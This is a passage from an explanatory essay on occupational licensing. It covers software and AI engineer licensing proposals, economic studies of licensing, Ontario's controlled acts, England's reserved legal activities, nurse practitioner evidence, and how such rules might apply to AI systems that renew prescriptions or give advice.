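One obstacle was the general exam on fundamentals, which candidates had to pass first. IEEE-USA InSight notes that many competent software engineers had not studied what it covered. The larger problem was that few of them needed a license. Tim Miller, who ran the exams for NCEES, said it was hard to get people to take an exam if state boards weren't regulating the profession. Software companies could hire whomever they liked, and programmers had no equivalent of the building department that turns away unsealed plans. The low numbers show that engineers won't go to much trouble for a license that neither the law nor their employers demand.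 They don't show whether a software license is possible or what a compulsory one would achieve.

### Licensing the people who build AI

In *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes making it illegal for engineers to build AI without a license. Engineers would study at accredited universities and follow binding codes of conduct. A body of AI engineers would set the requirements, and engineers who broke the rules could be fined or lose their licenses. People harmed by bad engineering could sue for malpractice.

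Sharma argues mainly that engineers understand these systems better than legislators or company directors do, and can act while a system is still being built. A licensed engineer whose employer told them to skip a safety check could also refuse on the ground that agreeing might end their career. She prefers licensing engineers to licensing companies because she thinks company licenses would entrench the largest firms, whereas licensed engineers could leave and start competitors.

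Critics reply that AI has no settled standards to enforce, much as the ACM argued about software. Sharma answers that professions start with crude rules against the worst practices and improve them later. For example, AI engineers can already test for bias and attack their own systems to find faults. The history of midwifery gives her some support, since a few simple rules appear to have saved many lives. But health officials knew which mistakes were killing mothers, and it is less clear that anyone has a similar short list of mistakes for AI.

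A second objection is that executives, not engineers, decide what a company builds. Sharma compares AI companies to hospitals, where administrators set budgets but cannot order doctors to commit malpractice. That protection helps only engineers who want to use it. Gillum was president of his own firm, and he still sealed drawings for the Hyatt that nobody had properly checked.

Sharma concedes that licensing could keep out newcomers and make insurance very expensive. The precedent for her proposal is also weaker than she suggests. About nine in ten electrical engineers have no license, yet she describes licensing as the familiar system in every other form of engineering, "from civil to electrical." AI companies would surely ask for their own industrial exemption, and if they got one, the law would not cover most of the people it was meant for.

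Without an exemption, someone would have to define building AI. Sharma would leave this to the licensing body so that the definition could change with the technology. But Oregon's board used a loose definition of engineering against a man with a theory about traffic lights, and AI engineers would have a financial interest in defining their own work broadly. Sharma would also have courts judge malpractice by the profession's own standards. An engineer who followed lax standards would then have a good defense, whereas the Missouri court refused to let custom excuse Duncan and Gillum.

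The comparison with construction is weakest for general-purpose models. Duncan knew his walkways would carry people across a hotel lobby, and he could have calculated whether they were strong enough. An engineer who approved a general-purpose model could vouch for the developer's tests, but not for a use that a clinic chose later, such as renewing prescriptions. A license to build AI would not settle who is responsible for those renewals.

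## What economists and courts found about licensing, 1945 to 2026

In *Income from Independent Professional Practice* (1945), the economists Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets compared the incomes of American doctors and dentists. Doctors earned about a third more. Their longer training could explain roughly half of the difference, and Friedman and Kuznets attributed much of the rest to the difficulty of getting into medicine. Economists have argued ever since about how much licensing protects buyers and how much it protects license holders.

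Kenneth Arrow gave a more favorable account of licensing in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963). A sick person can't try out a treatment before buying it and usually knows far less about it than the doctor. Arrow thought strict entry rules existed mainly to reduce the patient's uncertainty. Doctors gained from the rules too, but he doubted that their wishes alone could have won enough public support for such laws. A year earlier, in *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman had argued that certification would inform patients just as well and leave them free to choose someone cheaper.

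### One town under four rules

Suppose 100 patients in a town each need a practitioner to review a prescription before renewing it. Half have complicated conditions and half have simple ones. A quick review costs the practitioner $10 and is worth $20 to any patient. A careful review costs the practitioner $40 and is worth $90 to a patient with a complicated condition, whose drugs may interact, but only $30 to a patient with a simple one.

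Patients can't tell which kind of review they are getting. A practitioner who charges $40 for a careful review loses business to a rival who does a quick one, calls it careful and charges less. Competition pushes the price down to $10, everyone gets a quick review, and each patient is $10 better off. Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes a similar process with used cars. Buyers who can't spot a bad car will pay only for an average one, so owners of good cars keep them off the market.

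Now suppose the law requires a careful review, which raises the price to $40. Patients with complicated conditions gain $50 each, but those with simple conditions stop coming because the review is worth less than $40 to them. Suppose instead that the law requires an examination by a specialist, which costs $95. The examination is worth $100 to a patient with a complicated condition and $35 to one with a simple condition, so almost all of the benefit disappears.

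| Rule | Price | Patients served | Gain per complicated patient | Gain per simple patient | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | $10 | 100 | $10 | $10 | $1,000 |
| Careful review required | $40 | 50 | $50 | $0 | $2,500 |
| Specialist examination required | $95 | 50 | $5 | $0 | $250 |
| Trustworthy label, no ban | $10 or $40 | 100 | $50 | $10 | $3,000 |

A label produces the largest total because patients with simple conditions can still buy the quick review. This is Friedman's argument for certification, and it depends on patients knowing which kind of review they need. If 13 of the 50 patients with complicated conditions wrongly think theirs are simple and buy the quick review, the total falls to $2,480, slightly less than the total when the law requires a careful review.

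Hayne Leland worked out a more general version in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979), and the blog Healthcare Economist goes through his equations. Practitioners vary in quality from 0 to 1, and better ones could earn more in other work. Buyers see only the average quality, so everyone charges the same price. Practitioners stay only if that price at least matches what they could earn elsewhere, and q is the quality of the best who stay. If the law sets a minimum quality L, the number of patients served is proportional to q − L, and average quality is (L + q)/2. Raising L excludes the worst practitioners and so raises the average, which can raise the price enough to bring some better practitioners back. In this model, a low minimum is always better than none, but beyond some point the loss of supply outweighs the gain in quality.

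Standards do the most good where buyers care a lot about quality, don't cut back much when prices rise, and can get better quality at little extra cost. According to Healthcare Economist, medicine probably meets the first two conditions but not the third. Software might meet the third, because a developer who has built a careful prescription check can run it again at very little cost. A demanding standard for software could therefore price out fewer patients than the same standard for doctors, as long as the cost of approval doesn't leave only one or two sellers.

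Michael Metzger showed in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that Leland's case for minimum standards depends on his assumption that better practitioners have better alternatives. If the best practitioners have the least to gain from other work, a low price drives out the worst first, and a minimum standard may do no good.

Leland also found that a profession that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high. A requirement that keeps newcomers out benefits practitioners who already meet it. Most licensing laws also exempt existing practitioners from at least some new requirements, as Carollo and colleagues point out, so these practitioners can charge the higher prices that result from restricted entry without meeting all the requirements themselves.

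### Who gets a licensing law

Carollo and colleagues studied when states adopt these laws, using a database that covers more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020 and is built from the text of state and federal laws. Licensed occupations employed about 6 percent of American workers in 1950 and more than 20 percent in 2020. Even without new laws after 1950, the share would have risen to about 12 percent because occupations that already required a license grew.

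The study scored each occupation on how serious its mistakes could be and how much workers decide for themselves, on how complex the work is, and on how much contact workers have with other people. A computer model estimated the scores from official job descriptions, including some from 1939 and 1977, so that older laws could be compared with the jobs as they were at the time. In 2020, an occupation that scored one standard deviation higher for seriousness was 7 percentage points more likely to be regulated in a given state. The difference was also 7 points for complexity, and it was 9 points for personal contact.

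States also seem to have matched the type of rule to the problem. They tended to license work that was risky and complex, certify work that was complex but not very risky, and register work that was risky but not complex. Barbers and cosmetologists are an exception, because every state licenses them even though both occupations score below average on seriousness and complexity. Training requirements for barbers also changed more than the dangers of the work could have. According to a Cato Institute brief by Carollo and colleagues, some barbers around 1900 needed three years of training, and by the 1930s most states had cut the requirement dramatically.

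Besides public safety, immigration also influenced regulation. Between 1870 and 1940, an occupation was more likely to be regulated where its workers faced competition from new immigrants. Because immigrants may have chosen states for reasons connected with regulation, Carollo and colleagues used predicted arrivals instead of actual ones. They based the predictions on where earlier immigrants from the same country had settled and what jobs those immigrants did in other states. One extra predicted immigrant per native worker over five years, which would have been an enormous influx, raised the probability of regulation by 11 percent. Some of the laws required workers to be citizens or know English.

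New professional associations had a clearer effect. Carollo and colleagues collected the founding dates of 411 state associations in nine occupations, including nursing, accounting and law. Within five years of an association's founding, the occupation was about 20 percentage points more likely to be regulated than in states without one. Regulation had not been rising faster in those states beforehand. But practitioners may have founded some associations because they had already decided to ask for a law, in which case the association was a means rather than a cause. Civil engineers' state associations had no visible effect, which fits the theory because their national society at first opposed licensing.

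States permanently repealed fewer than 5 percent of the policies in the database, and several of those repeals came after the occupation had almost disappeared, as with horseshoers and watchmakers. More than half of all certification and registration rules later became licenses, which might worry a legislature that plans to start by only registering AI systems. That tendency may have weakened, though. Before 1940, an existing registration rule more than doubled the chance that a state would adopt a license in a given year, but since 1980 it has had no measurable effect.

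Carollo and colleagues retell a possibly invented story from 1952 in which a governor asks tradesmen whether they want a license to protect the public or to create a monopoly. Their spokesman answers that they are "interested in a little of each." The data suggest that states passed licensing laws for a similar mix of reasons, but they don't show whether the laws worked.

### Fewer workers and higher wages

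*How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?* (Blair and Chung, 2019) compared places on either side of state borders where one state licensed an occupation and the other did not. People on both sides of a border have similar jobs and customers, so a sudden difference at the border probably comes from the law. Licensing reduced the number of workers in an occupation by 17 to 27 percent. In a research brief, Blair and Chung also cite a finding by Janna Johnson and Morris Kleiner that state-specific licenses reduce migration between states by 36 percent, while national licenses have no such effect.

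Having fewer workers is not always bad for the public. When low-quality medical schools closed, the number of doctors also fell, but death rates apparently fell too. To judge whether licensing is worthwhile, economists need to measure what buyers get in return.

Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, inferred it from what people buy. If licensing raises prices but customers cut back less than they normally would, they must value the licensed service more. Kleiner and Soltas used a federal survey that has asked workers about licenses since 2015. For each occupation in each state, they estimated an equation of this form:

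ln(E) = occupation effect + state effect + b·S + error

E is the number of people employed in the occupation, and S is the share of them who hold a license. As in the midwife study, the two effects allow for general differences, here between occupations and between states. With those differences accounted for, the coefficient b shows whether an occupation employs fewer people in states where a larger share of its workers hold licenses.

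Kleiner and Soltas estimated that licensing an entire occupation reduced employment by about 29 percent, raised hourly wages by 15 percent, and reduced the total value that workers and customers got from the occupation by about 12 percent. Workers bore about 70 percent of that loss even though wages rose, because getting a license took about 1.4 years on average and higher pay made up for only about 60 percent of that burden. Workers already in the occupation often avoided the burden, so they could still gain from licensing.

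Customers were willing to pay more for licensed work, which offset about 80 percent of the increase in price. Their overall loss was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimated fall in employment is also uncertain, because it shrank to about 8 percent and was no longer statistically significant when Kleiner and Soltas compared only similar occupations within the same state.

Customers may not pay much attention to licenses. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2024), Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues studied a large website where people hire plumbers, painters and other home service workers. The site displayed a worker's license only after checking it, so the same worker appeared first without it and later with it. Seeing the license barely changed customers' choices, while reviews and prices affected them a great deal. Across states and occupations, stricter licensing went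 with less competition and higher prices, but not with better reviews or more returning customers.

Customer reviews, however, are little help in detecting wiring that will catch fire in ten years. Outcomes that would be better evidence are hard to measure because serious failures are rare and often come late. The Institute for Justice, which opposes most licensing, lists in its *Appendix C* a study that used flight delays to evaluate a law meant to make airline pilots safer. The results were mixed, but flight delays could hardly show whether the law prevented crashes.

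These studies also include little evidence on doctors, whom every state licenses. Conversable Economist (2026) quotes figures from Joshua Gottlieb and Sean Nicholson on how slowly the supply of doctors has grown. Between 1980 and 2025, the U.S. population over 64 grew by 140 percent, while first-year places in traditional medical schools grew by 34 percent. In 2025 there were 2.3 applicants for each place. The United States has 2.7 practicing physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.8 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Licensing laws don't explain all of this, but when a state licenses only graduates of approved schools, the number of places at those schools limits the supply of new doctors. A shortage of doctors also increases the drawbacks of requiring a doctor to approve every routine renewal.

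### Why licensing midwives could still save lives

Licensing midwives in the early twentieth century appears to have reduced maternal deaths by about 7 percent. This can be true even if licensing the average occupation today does more harm than good. Kleiner and Soltas could estimate effects only for occupations that some states license and others don't, such as opticians, security guards and dental assistants. States have presumably already licensed the occupations with the strongest case for it, so those on which they still differ are likely to be the ones where a license adds least.

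Kleiner and Soltas found some support for this in their data. Customers valued a license more in occupations that more states licensed. If this trend extends to occupations that every state licenses, customers there would pay about 50 percent more for licensed work, enough to make licensing worthwhile. But this is an extrapolation, and Kleiner and Soltas say their main results are uninformative about doctors and lawyers.

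The midwifery laws also began under different conditions. A few lessons could prevent known and fatal mistakes, so the laws moved patients from the first row of the imaginary town's table toward the second. An optician's license today adds requirements in a market where customers can already read reviews and sue sellers, so it has less to correct and is more likely to move customers into the third row.

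The two kinds of study also measure different benefits. Anderson and colleagues counted deaths among mothers. Kleiner and Soltas counted only benefits that customers recognized and were willing to pay for, which leaves out harm to other people and dangers that customers underestimate. A mother who did not know that unwashed hands could spread a fatal infection would not have paid extra for a midwife who washed them. Kleiner and Soltas acknowledge this gap, but they calculate that harm to others would have to be about as large as the benefit customers perceive to change their result, and they doubt that it is in the occupations they studied.

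### The dentists and the teeth whiteners

Courts had given licensing boards wide freedom since *Dent v. West Virginia*. *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) limited that freedom under antitrust law, which forbids competitors to band together to shut out rivals. North Carolina's board had eight members: six practicing dentists elected by other dentists, a dental hygienist, and a member of the public.

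Dentists in the state began whitening teeth in the 1990s and earned substantial fees from it. By 2003, non-dentists were offering the service for less in places such as shopping malls. Dentists complained to the board, most of them more concerned about the low prices than about any danger to customers. The board then sent at least 47 letters on official stationery telling whiteners and their suppliers to stop. Many of the letters warned that unlicensed dentistry was a crime. The board also wrote to mall operators. The whiteners stopped offering the service, though state law did not say whether whitening teeth counted as dentistry.

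The board could have asked a court to stop the whiteners, and a judge would then have had to decide whether they were practicing dentistry. Instead it sent letters, deciding for itself what counted as dentistry in a way that favored its members' businesses. The FTC ruled that this illegally restrained competition. It rejected the board's safety argument, citing considerable evidence that nondentists could whiten teeth safely.

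The board replied that it was a state agency and so was exempt. Since 1943 the U.S. Supreme Court had held that antitrust law does not prevent a state from restricting competition as a matter of its own policy. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for six of the nine justices, held that the exemption does not automatically cover a board controlled by people who work in the market it regulates. Such a board is exempt only if the state has clearly chosen to displace competition and actively supervises the board. The supervisor must examine the substance of a decision, have the power to veto or change it, and not be active in the same market. North Carolina had not supervised the letters.

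Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought a state agency remained one no matter how the state staffed it. Practitioners already sat on medical and dental boards when Congress passed the main antitrust law in 1890. He also asked how many practitioners it took to control a board, and why the Court worried about capture only when the regulators were practitioners, since an industry can capture other officials too.

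To prove that a board without immunity broke the law, a challenger must still show that it restricted competition unreasonably. A state legislature can also still reserve teeth whitening to dentists with a one-sentence law. The decision mainly affects boards that stretch a vague law on their own authority. If a board of practicing doctors ordered an AI company to stop renewing prescriptions, the board could face the same challenge. The risk would be lower in a state like Utah, where the medical board only advises the department that makes the decisions, as long as the department really reviews the board's advice.

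### Reasons that have little to do with harm

The FTC and most economists judge licensing by whether it protects buyers from bad work. The legal scholar Nick Robinson argues in *The Multiple Justifications of Occupational Licensing* (2018) that this test is too narrow. He agrees that states license too many occupations, but argues that licensing can also support trust, professional knowledge and independence from the market.

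Trust matters because some services work only if people reveal things they would rather hide. A patient who lies about drinking may get a dangerous prescription. A license can help by attaching duties of loyalty and confidentiality to the job and penalizing those who break them. Customers would presumably pay for some of this protection, so Kleiner and Soltas's method may already count part of its value.

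Professional knowledge is harder to price. When doctors train students, report unusual cases and argue about treatments, other doctors' patients also benefit. Robinson argues that licensing helps to create a community that shares this work. Practitioners who expect to stay in a profession for decades also have more reason to invest in it. The same community can be slow to accept outsiders' ideas. The Eclectics and homeopaths would have made this complaint about medicine, although their own ideas were often wrong too.

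Of the arguments for licensing, professional independence bears most directly on AI. Sharma relies on it when she expects licensed engineers to refuse orders to skip safety checks, since an employer can't replace them with someone unlicensed. But the bar used a similar argument against the auto clubs without evidence of harm, so courts have reason to ask for such evidence.

An AI system has no livelihood to protect, and the company that owns it can change its instructions at any time. A state that wanted to preserve professional independence would have to give someone else the power to refuse, such as a doctor who could suspend the system's renewals without being fired for it. A doctor who only lends their name to the system would not be enough.

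## From whole professions to lists of acts: reforms since 1991

Before 1991, only licensed physicians could practice medicine in Ontario, but no statute defined medicine. Alan Schwartz, who led the province's review of its health care laws, told legislators that people always cited a court case from about 1905, which held that medicine is what doctors do. Enforcing that literally would have stopped a great deal of ordinary care by other people. The Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *Regulated Health Professions Act, 1991, and companion legislation* (1991) records his argument for reserving a list of dangerous acts instead.

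The review began work in 1983 and took almost six years. Seventy-five groups asked the province to regulate them, and Schwartz's staff counted almost 500 separate issues, many of them conflicting demands. He thought much of this was about status and income, which he did not consider proper aims of regulation. The old law, he said, granted "unnecessarily wide and ill-defined monopolies." He argued that a profession should get exclusive rights only over acts that strong evidence showed to be dangerous when unqualified people performed them. For everything else, patients should be free to choose whom they saw, and hospitals free to assign work to whoever could do it.

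### Fourteen controlled acts

Ontario's *Regulated Health Professions Act, 1991* now lists 14 "controlled acts," its name for reserved acts. Several involve entering the body or applying force to it: cutting below the skin, giving injections, setting bones, putting an instrument or finger past certain points in the body's openings, and moving the joints of the spine beyond their usual range with a "fast, low amplitude thrust." Others are managing labor or delivering a baby, applying certain forms of energy, and testing for allergies in ways that can set off a serious reaction. The list also covers prescribing or dispensing drugs, glasses or contact lenses; prescribing hearing aids; and fitting dental appliances. The remaining two, telling a patient a diagnosis and treating a serious mental disorder with psychotherapy, consist mostly of talk.

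Each profession has its own statute, which authorizes its members to perform some of the acts on the list, and the same act can appear in several statutes. Anyone else who performs a listed act while providing health care risks a fine of up to C$25,000, a year in jail, or both for a first offense. Work that is not on the list is mostly open to everyone, although the province still protects professional titles such as "doctor."

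An authorized professional may also delegate a controlled act, subject to the rules of their own profession, even to someone who belongs to no profession. The Act makes exceptions for emergencies, supervised students, Indigenous healers treating members of their own communities, and treatment by prayer. People may also give injections to members of their own household, so a father can inject his daughter's insulin but can't prescribe it.

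Renewing the blood pressure patient's prescription is a controlled act because it is prescribing. As in Utah, the ban applies to a "person." If a clinic's receptionist renewed the prescription without authority, the clinic would also commit an offense, and if it were a business corporation, so would any director who had permitted it. But these clauses apply only when an employee has broken the law. Software isn't an employee, so a prosecutor would have to show that the company itself had prescribed the drug. The Act does offer a simple way to permit such a system. With the cabinet's approval, the health minister can exempt an activity by regulation and attach conditions.

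### Diagnosis and the harm clause

The diagnosis clause caused the most trouble. It restricts who may tell a patient that a particular disease or disorder is causing the symptoms, when the patient can be expected to rely on the answer, but it leaves people free to work out what is wrong. Audiologists and speech-language pathologists complained that they would have to send patients back to a family doctor to be told the diagnosis. Schwartz answered that a physiotherapist who says "you have a sore shoulder" is describing a symptom, while a diagnosis identifies the root cause, and that courts would apply the distinction sensibly. He admitted he could not prove this to anyone who expected otherwise.

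Tony Martin, a legislator from northern Ontario, still feared that patients in remote towns with no doctor nearby would get treatment after treatment for a problem that nobody there was allowed to name. He compared this to his experience with a mechanic who kept replacing the starter in his car until another mechanic found that a damaged flywheel was breaking the starters. Schwartz replied that a town's need for diagnosis doesn't make anyone there able to provide it.

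The clause would apply more easily to a chatbot that told a user "Your headaches come from high blood pressure" than to one that said "Headaches have many causes." Only the first answer names a disease as the cause of the user's symptoms, and many users would rely on it. A court would still have to decide whether the chatbot's owner was providing health care services.

Schwartz was sure that his list had gaps, so he also wanted a general "harm clause." The government had left it out of the bill, partly because clergy and social workers feared prosecution. He urged legislators to put it back, arguing that they could repeal it in two or three years if it proved too broad, but that if they waited for evidence that they needed it, someone would have to be badly hurt first. The Act does contain such a clause, which allows only members of a health profession, working within its scope of practice,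 to treat or advise people about their health where serious bodily harm is reasonably foreseeable. The legislature met the clergy's objection by exempting counseling about emotional, social, educational or spiritual matters.

Ontario thus combined the two methods that had separated British from American drug law, a named list and a general test.

A representative of staff nurses told the Legislative Assembly of Ontario (1991) that controlling "certain hazardous acts" would not protect the public, and asked the province to license entire scopes of practice instead. Otherwise, the nurses expected the number of unlicensed health care workers to grow. Nurses stood to lose work to these workers, but their safety concern was also reasonable, because a long series of small failures can harm a patient even if none of them involves a controlled act. The law took effect across the province at once,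 so researchers can't compare early and late adopters within Ontario, as they can with American states that licensed midwives at different times.

### Which conversations count as psychotherapy

Ontario's legislature approved psychotherapy as the fourteenth controlled act in 2007, but the clause did not take effect until December 30, 2017. According to CMHO's *Adapting to the Regulation of Psychotherapy in Ontario*, mental health workers then had two more years to join a professional college (the province's term for a licensing board) or stop performing the act. Members of six colleges, including those for nurses, physicians, psychologists and social workers, may perform it.

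The drafters had to separate psychotherapy from all the other conversations in which one person tries to make another feel better. The College of Occupational Therapists of Ontario's *Understanding When Psychotherapy is a Controlled Act* (2016), written jointly with four other colleges, divides the definition into five elements:

1. The practitioner is treating someone, in response to an assessed need or diagnosis.
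2. The treatment uses a recognized psychotherapy technique.
3. It works through a therapeutic relationship, with clear professional boundaries.
4. The client has a serious disorder of thought, cognition, mood, emotional regulation, perception or memory.
5. The disorder may seriously impair the client's judgment, insight, behavior, communication or social functioning.

If any element is missing, the conversation falls outside the controlled act. Suppose a man is so depressed that he has stopped going to work. A therapist who gives him weekly cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to question harmful patterns of thought, is performing the act. Anyone could lawfully use the same exercises with a client who is mildly nervous about public speaking, because that client has no serious disorder. The depressed man's sister can listen to him every night without treating him. He still meets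 the definition if medication hides his symptoms, because practitioners must consider how impaired he might be without it.

*Controlled Act of Psychotherapy*, from the provincial psychotherapists' college (CRPO), lists many other activities that fall outside the controlled act if they are all the provider does: advice, help with coping strategies, single-session counseling, spiritual guidance, teaching people to regulate their emotions, and crisis intervention. Crisis intervention is on the list even though a person in crisis is in more danger than most therapy clients. A province that needs volunteers on crisis lines can't reasonably make their work a crime.

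This wording protects ordinary kindness, but the act is hard to recognize from outside. An inspector can identify an injection by watching it, but an inspector reading a transcript of a therapy session also needs to know how ill the client was and what kind of relationship the client and therapist had.

The line is even harder to draw when a chatbot leads the depressed man through the same exercises for six months. The chatbot uses a recognized technique, and the man has a serious disorder. Its owner could say that the product offers only coaching, that nobody assessed him, and that a person can't have a therapeutic relationship with software, though the man might disagree about the relationship. The harm clause may not cover the chatbot, because it exempts emotional counseling. Being outside Ontario wouldn't exempt the owner, since CRPO applies the rule to providers elsewhere who serve clients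 in Ontario by video. American states that have recently banned AI therapy had to draw the same line.

### Six legal activities in England

England and Wales also reserve a short list of acts, but in law rather than health care. The six activities in *Legal Services Act 2007, Schedule 2* (2007) are appearing in court for others, conducting litigation, preparing certain documents (mainly for property transfers and court cases), preparing the papers needed to settle a dead person's estate, notarial work, and administering oaths. Doing any of them without authorization or an exemption is a crime.

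*Reserved legal activities*, published by the Legal Services Board, which oversees the professions' own regulators, explains that anyone may do other legal work, including giving legal advice. An English accountant can tell a client what the tax code allows without risking the kind of offense that Missouri's definition creates. In England, Marilyn Brumbaugh, the Florida typist, could have told her customers which divorce form they needed. Anyone may also write wills for money, because the Act expressly excludes wills from the documents it reserves.

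As in Ontario, several professions share most of the activities on the English list. Licensed conveyancers, who specialize in transfers of property, compete with solicitors for that work, and some accountants may prepare probate papers. The two lists differ in their origins. Earlier laws already regulated all six English activities, according to the explanatory notes to the *Legal Services Act 2007*. The legal scholar Stephen Mayson looked for a coherent policy behind them and found none. The monopoly on conveyancing dates from 1804, when Prime Minister William Pitt wanted to placate an unhappy legal profession, according to Legal Futures' *LSB "unwise" to change reserved activities without proper criteria, warns Mayson*.

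A list with such origins can easily reserve the wrong part of a job. Violet and McCrone (2023) reviewed the six activities for the Legal Services Board in *Mapping unregulated legal services*, relying heavily on an earlier study by Britain's competition authority. The authority supported reserving the two courtroom activities, because bad work there can do severe and perhaps irreparable harm, but was much less convinced about the other four. In a house sale, the law reserves preparing the transfer documents, but the larger dangers are that nobody checks whether ownership has changed hands or that someone mishandles the buyer's money. For an estate, the law reserves preparing the probate papers but lets anyone write the will or, after the death, handle the dead person's money, where the authority saw the greatest risk.

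The board had found some evidence of harm from unregulated services, including in wills and estates, but decided that the harm was not great enough to justify a full review, "particularly given the low priority" that the government would probably give to any changes. The decision was as much about how to use a regulator's time as about whether open advice is safe. Violet and McCrone also report that unregulated providers have broadened the market and increased competition since the Act. This evidence does not show what happens when a country opens legal advice to everyone, because lawyers had no monopoly on general advice before the Act.

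More recent criticism has focused more on the regulators than on the list. Lloyd (2026), in *The Legal Services Board Independent Public Bodies Review*, found that the board had "lost its way" and that consumers were less well protected than they might have been. The review followed a series of scandals, failures of major law firms and growing numbers of complaints, so authorized firms can evidently do a lot of damage too. Lloyd notes that the growth of AI has led to more calls for regulation by activity, and he recommends that the Ministry of Justice review by 2029 what the law should cover.

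### Doing a task and carrying on an activity

Even a short list of acts needs interpretation. In September 2025, an English High Court judge ruled that staff without authorization could support a lawyer who was conducting litigation but could not conduct it themselves, even under supervision. Law firms and free legal advice centers had long let experienced paralegals file claims and serve documents, and after the ruling this appeared to be a crime.

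The Court of Appeal's *Julia Mazur and another -v- Charles Russell Speechlys LLP, and others* (2026) reversed the ruling the following March. *Mazur in the Court of Appeal*, a lawyers' commentary, sets out the court's reasoning. The conduct of litigation consists of tasks, such as filing a claim, and the person who "carries on" the activity is whoever directs, controls and takes responsibility for those tasks. A paralegal who files a claim for a solicitor therefore performs a reserved task without committing the offense, as long as the solicitor remains responsible. The judges also read the conduct of litigation narrowly, to cover formal steps in a case but not legal advice, letters to the other side or gathering evidence.

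The solicitor does not have to approve every document. For routine, high-volume work, general instructions and checks on a sample may be enough, while risky or complex cases need closer attention. But the solicitor cannot supervise in name only. According to the Law Society's *Mazur and the conduct of litigation*, the court required "proper direction, management supervision and control." Utah's renewal program requires less of its clinicians.

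The court was discussing human staff and did not decide whether a solicitor can delegate to software in the same way. But its distinction would apply fairly well to software, because it depends on who controls the work and is responsible for it. That question matters to the AI law firms that have begun to operate in England.

### What happened when nurses could act alone

Ontario and England let several professions perform the same reserved act. The best evidence on whether this is safe comes from American nurse practitioners, who have graduate training and can diagnose and prescribe. Only some states require a doctor to supervise them.

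Mary Mundinger and colleagues ran the best-known trial, *Primary Care Outcomes in Patients Treated by Nurse Practitioners or Physicians* (2000). They randomly assigned 1,316 patients in New York to primary care from either nurse practitioners or doctors, who had the same authority. After six months the two groups were in similar health. Among patients with high blood pressure, the lower of the two readings averaged 82 under nurse practitioners and 85 under doctors, a small difference in the nurses' favor. Six months is too short to show most of the strokes that poor treatment would cause, and all the clinicians worked at one medical center, where help was close by. A 2018 Cochrane review by Miranda Laurant and colleagues, *Nurses as Substitutes for Doctors in Primary Care*, pooled 18 randomized trials and concluded that nurses probably achieve similar or better results. However, many of the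 nurses in those trials lacked full legal independence.

Studies of state laws bear more directly on a legislature's decision. Morris Kleiner and colleagues found in *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (2016) that the price of a routine child checkup fell by 3 to 16 percent where nurse practitioners could work more independently. Infant mortality and malpractice premiums did not change, though both are crude measures of checkup quality. Jeffrey Traczynski and Victoria Udalova found in *Nurse Practitioner Independence, Health Care Utilization, and Health Outcomes* (2018) that independence led to more routine checkups and fewer emergency visits for conditions that ordinary care can manage.

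The most serious evidence on the other side is *The Productivity of Professions* (2022), by David Chan and Yiqun Chen. They studied emergency departments run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, which had recently let nurse practitioners work without supervision. Chan and Chen used the number of nurse practitioners on duty when a patient arrived, which affects the patient's chance of seeing one for reasons unrelated to the illness. Comparing each group's patients directly would mislead, because hospitals tend to give nurse practitioners the easier cases.

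Seeing a nurse practitioner instead of a doctor lengthened the visit by 11 percent and raised preventable hospital admissions over the next 30 days by 20 percent. But performance varied far more within each profession than between them. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner would perform better than a randomly chosen doctor 38 percent of the time. A license based on years of training is therefore a rough guide to who does good work, even when the professions differ on average.

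Opioid prescribing gives another reason for caution. In *Opioid Prescribing by Primary Care Providers* (2020), M. James Lozada and colleagues found that, among clinicians who treated Medicare patients, nurse practitioners and physician assistants were more than 20 times as likely to overprescribe opioids in states that let them prescribe independently as in states that restricted them. The study compared states at one point in time, so differences between the states and their patients could explain part of the gap. Most nurse practitioners did not overprescribe, even in states that let them prescribe independently.

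These results conflict less than they seem, because they concern different kinds of work. Nurse practitioners did as well as doctors at continuing care for common conditions, but worse in emergency rooms, where patients arrive with unexplained symptoms and a wrong guess can have serious consequences. That supports authorizing particular acts, as Ontario does, over admitting an occupation to the whole of medicine or excluding it entirely. The results provide little direct evidence about software, whose mistakes may be quite unlike a nurse's.

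### Utah and Arizona open the market for legal help

Two American states have tried something similar with legal services. In 2020 Utah's Supreme Court opened a supervised pilot in which companies with nonlawyer owners could sell legal services, and some could use nonlawyers or software to give legal advice. Arizona's Supreme Court ended its ban on nonlawyer ownership of law firms in January 2021. It licenses these companies but, unlike Utah, requires all of them to use lawyers or other licensed people for the reserved work.

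Utah collected unusual data by requiring companies to report regularly how many services they had delivered and what complaints they had received. The state looked for three kinds of harm: customers getting a wrong or inappropriate legal result, failing to use their legal rights because of ignorance or bad advice, and buying a service they didn't need. Complaints of harm were rare, at roughly one for every several thousand services. In *Legal Innovation After Reform* (2022), David Freeman Engstrom, Lucy Ricca and colleagues at Stanford found no sign of substantial harm to consumers in either state. Ricca had earlier run the Utah office that supervised the program.

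A low complaint rate is weaker evidence than it looks. Complaints, like the injuries that bar officials could recall, leave out customers who never discover a mistake. The rate also depends on what counts as a service. A company that completes thousands of simple forms can lower the rate for a whole program, even if a few customers with complicated cases did badly. Utah also had no comparable figure for ordinary lawyers, so nobody could say whether one complaint in several thousand was better or worse than usual.

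Utah's Supreme Court later tightened the conditions for taking part, requiring companies to show that they offered something new and reached Utah residents whom the existing market served poorly. The complaint figures do not explain this change. The number of participants fell from 39 in 2022 to 11 in 2025. A company that planned to serve the whole country from one state had less reason to stay once it had to prove its value to Utah residents. Over the same period, Arizona's program kept growing and passed 100 licensed companies, many of them in personal injury work, which lawyers were already eager to do.

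## Software begins to perform reserved acts, 1999 to 2024

In *Mazur*, England's Court of Appeal had to decide who carries on a legal activity when a paralegal performs the tasks. American courts had faced much the same question about software since the 1990s. If a customer answers a program's questions and the program produces a will, the law could treat the customer, the publisher or the programmer as the person who prepared it. Regulators of investment advice and driving later faced the same choice and decided differently.

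### A label instead of a license

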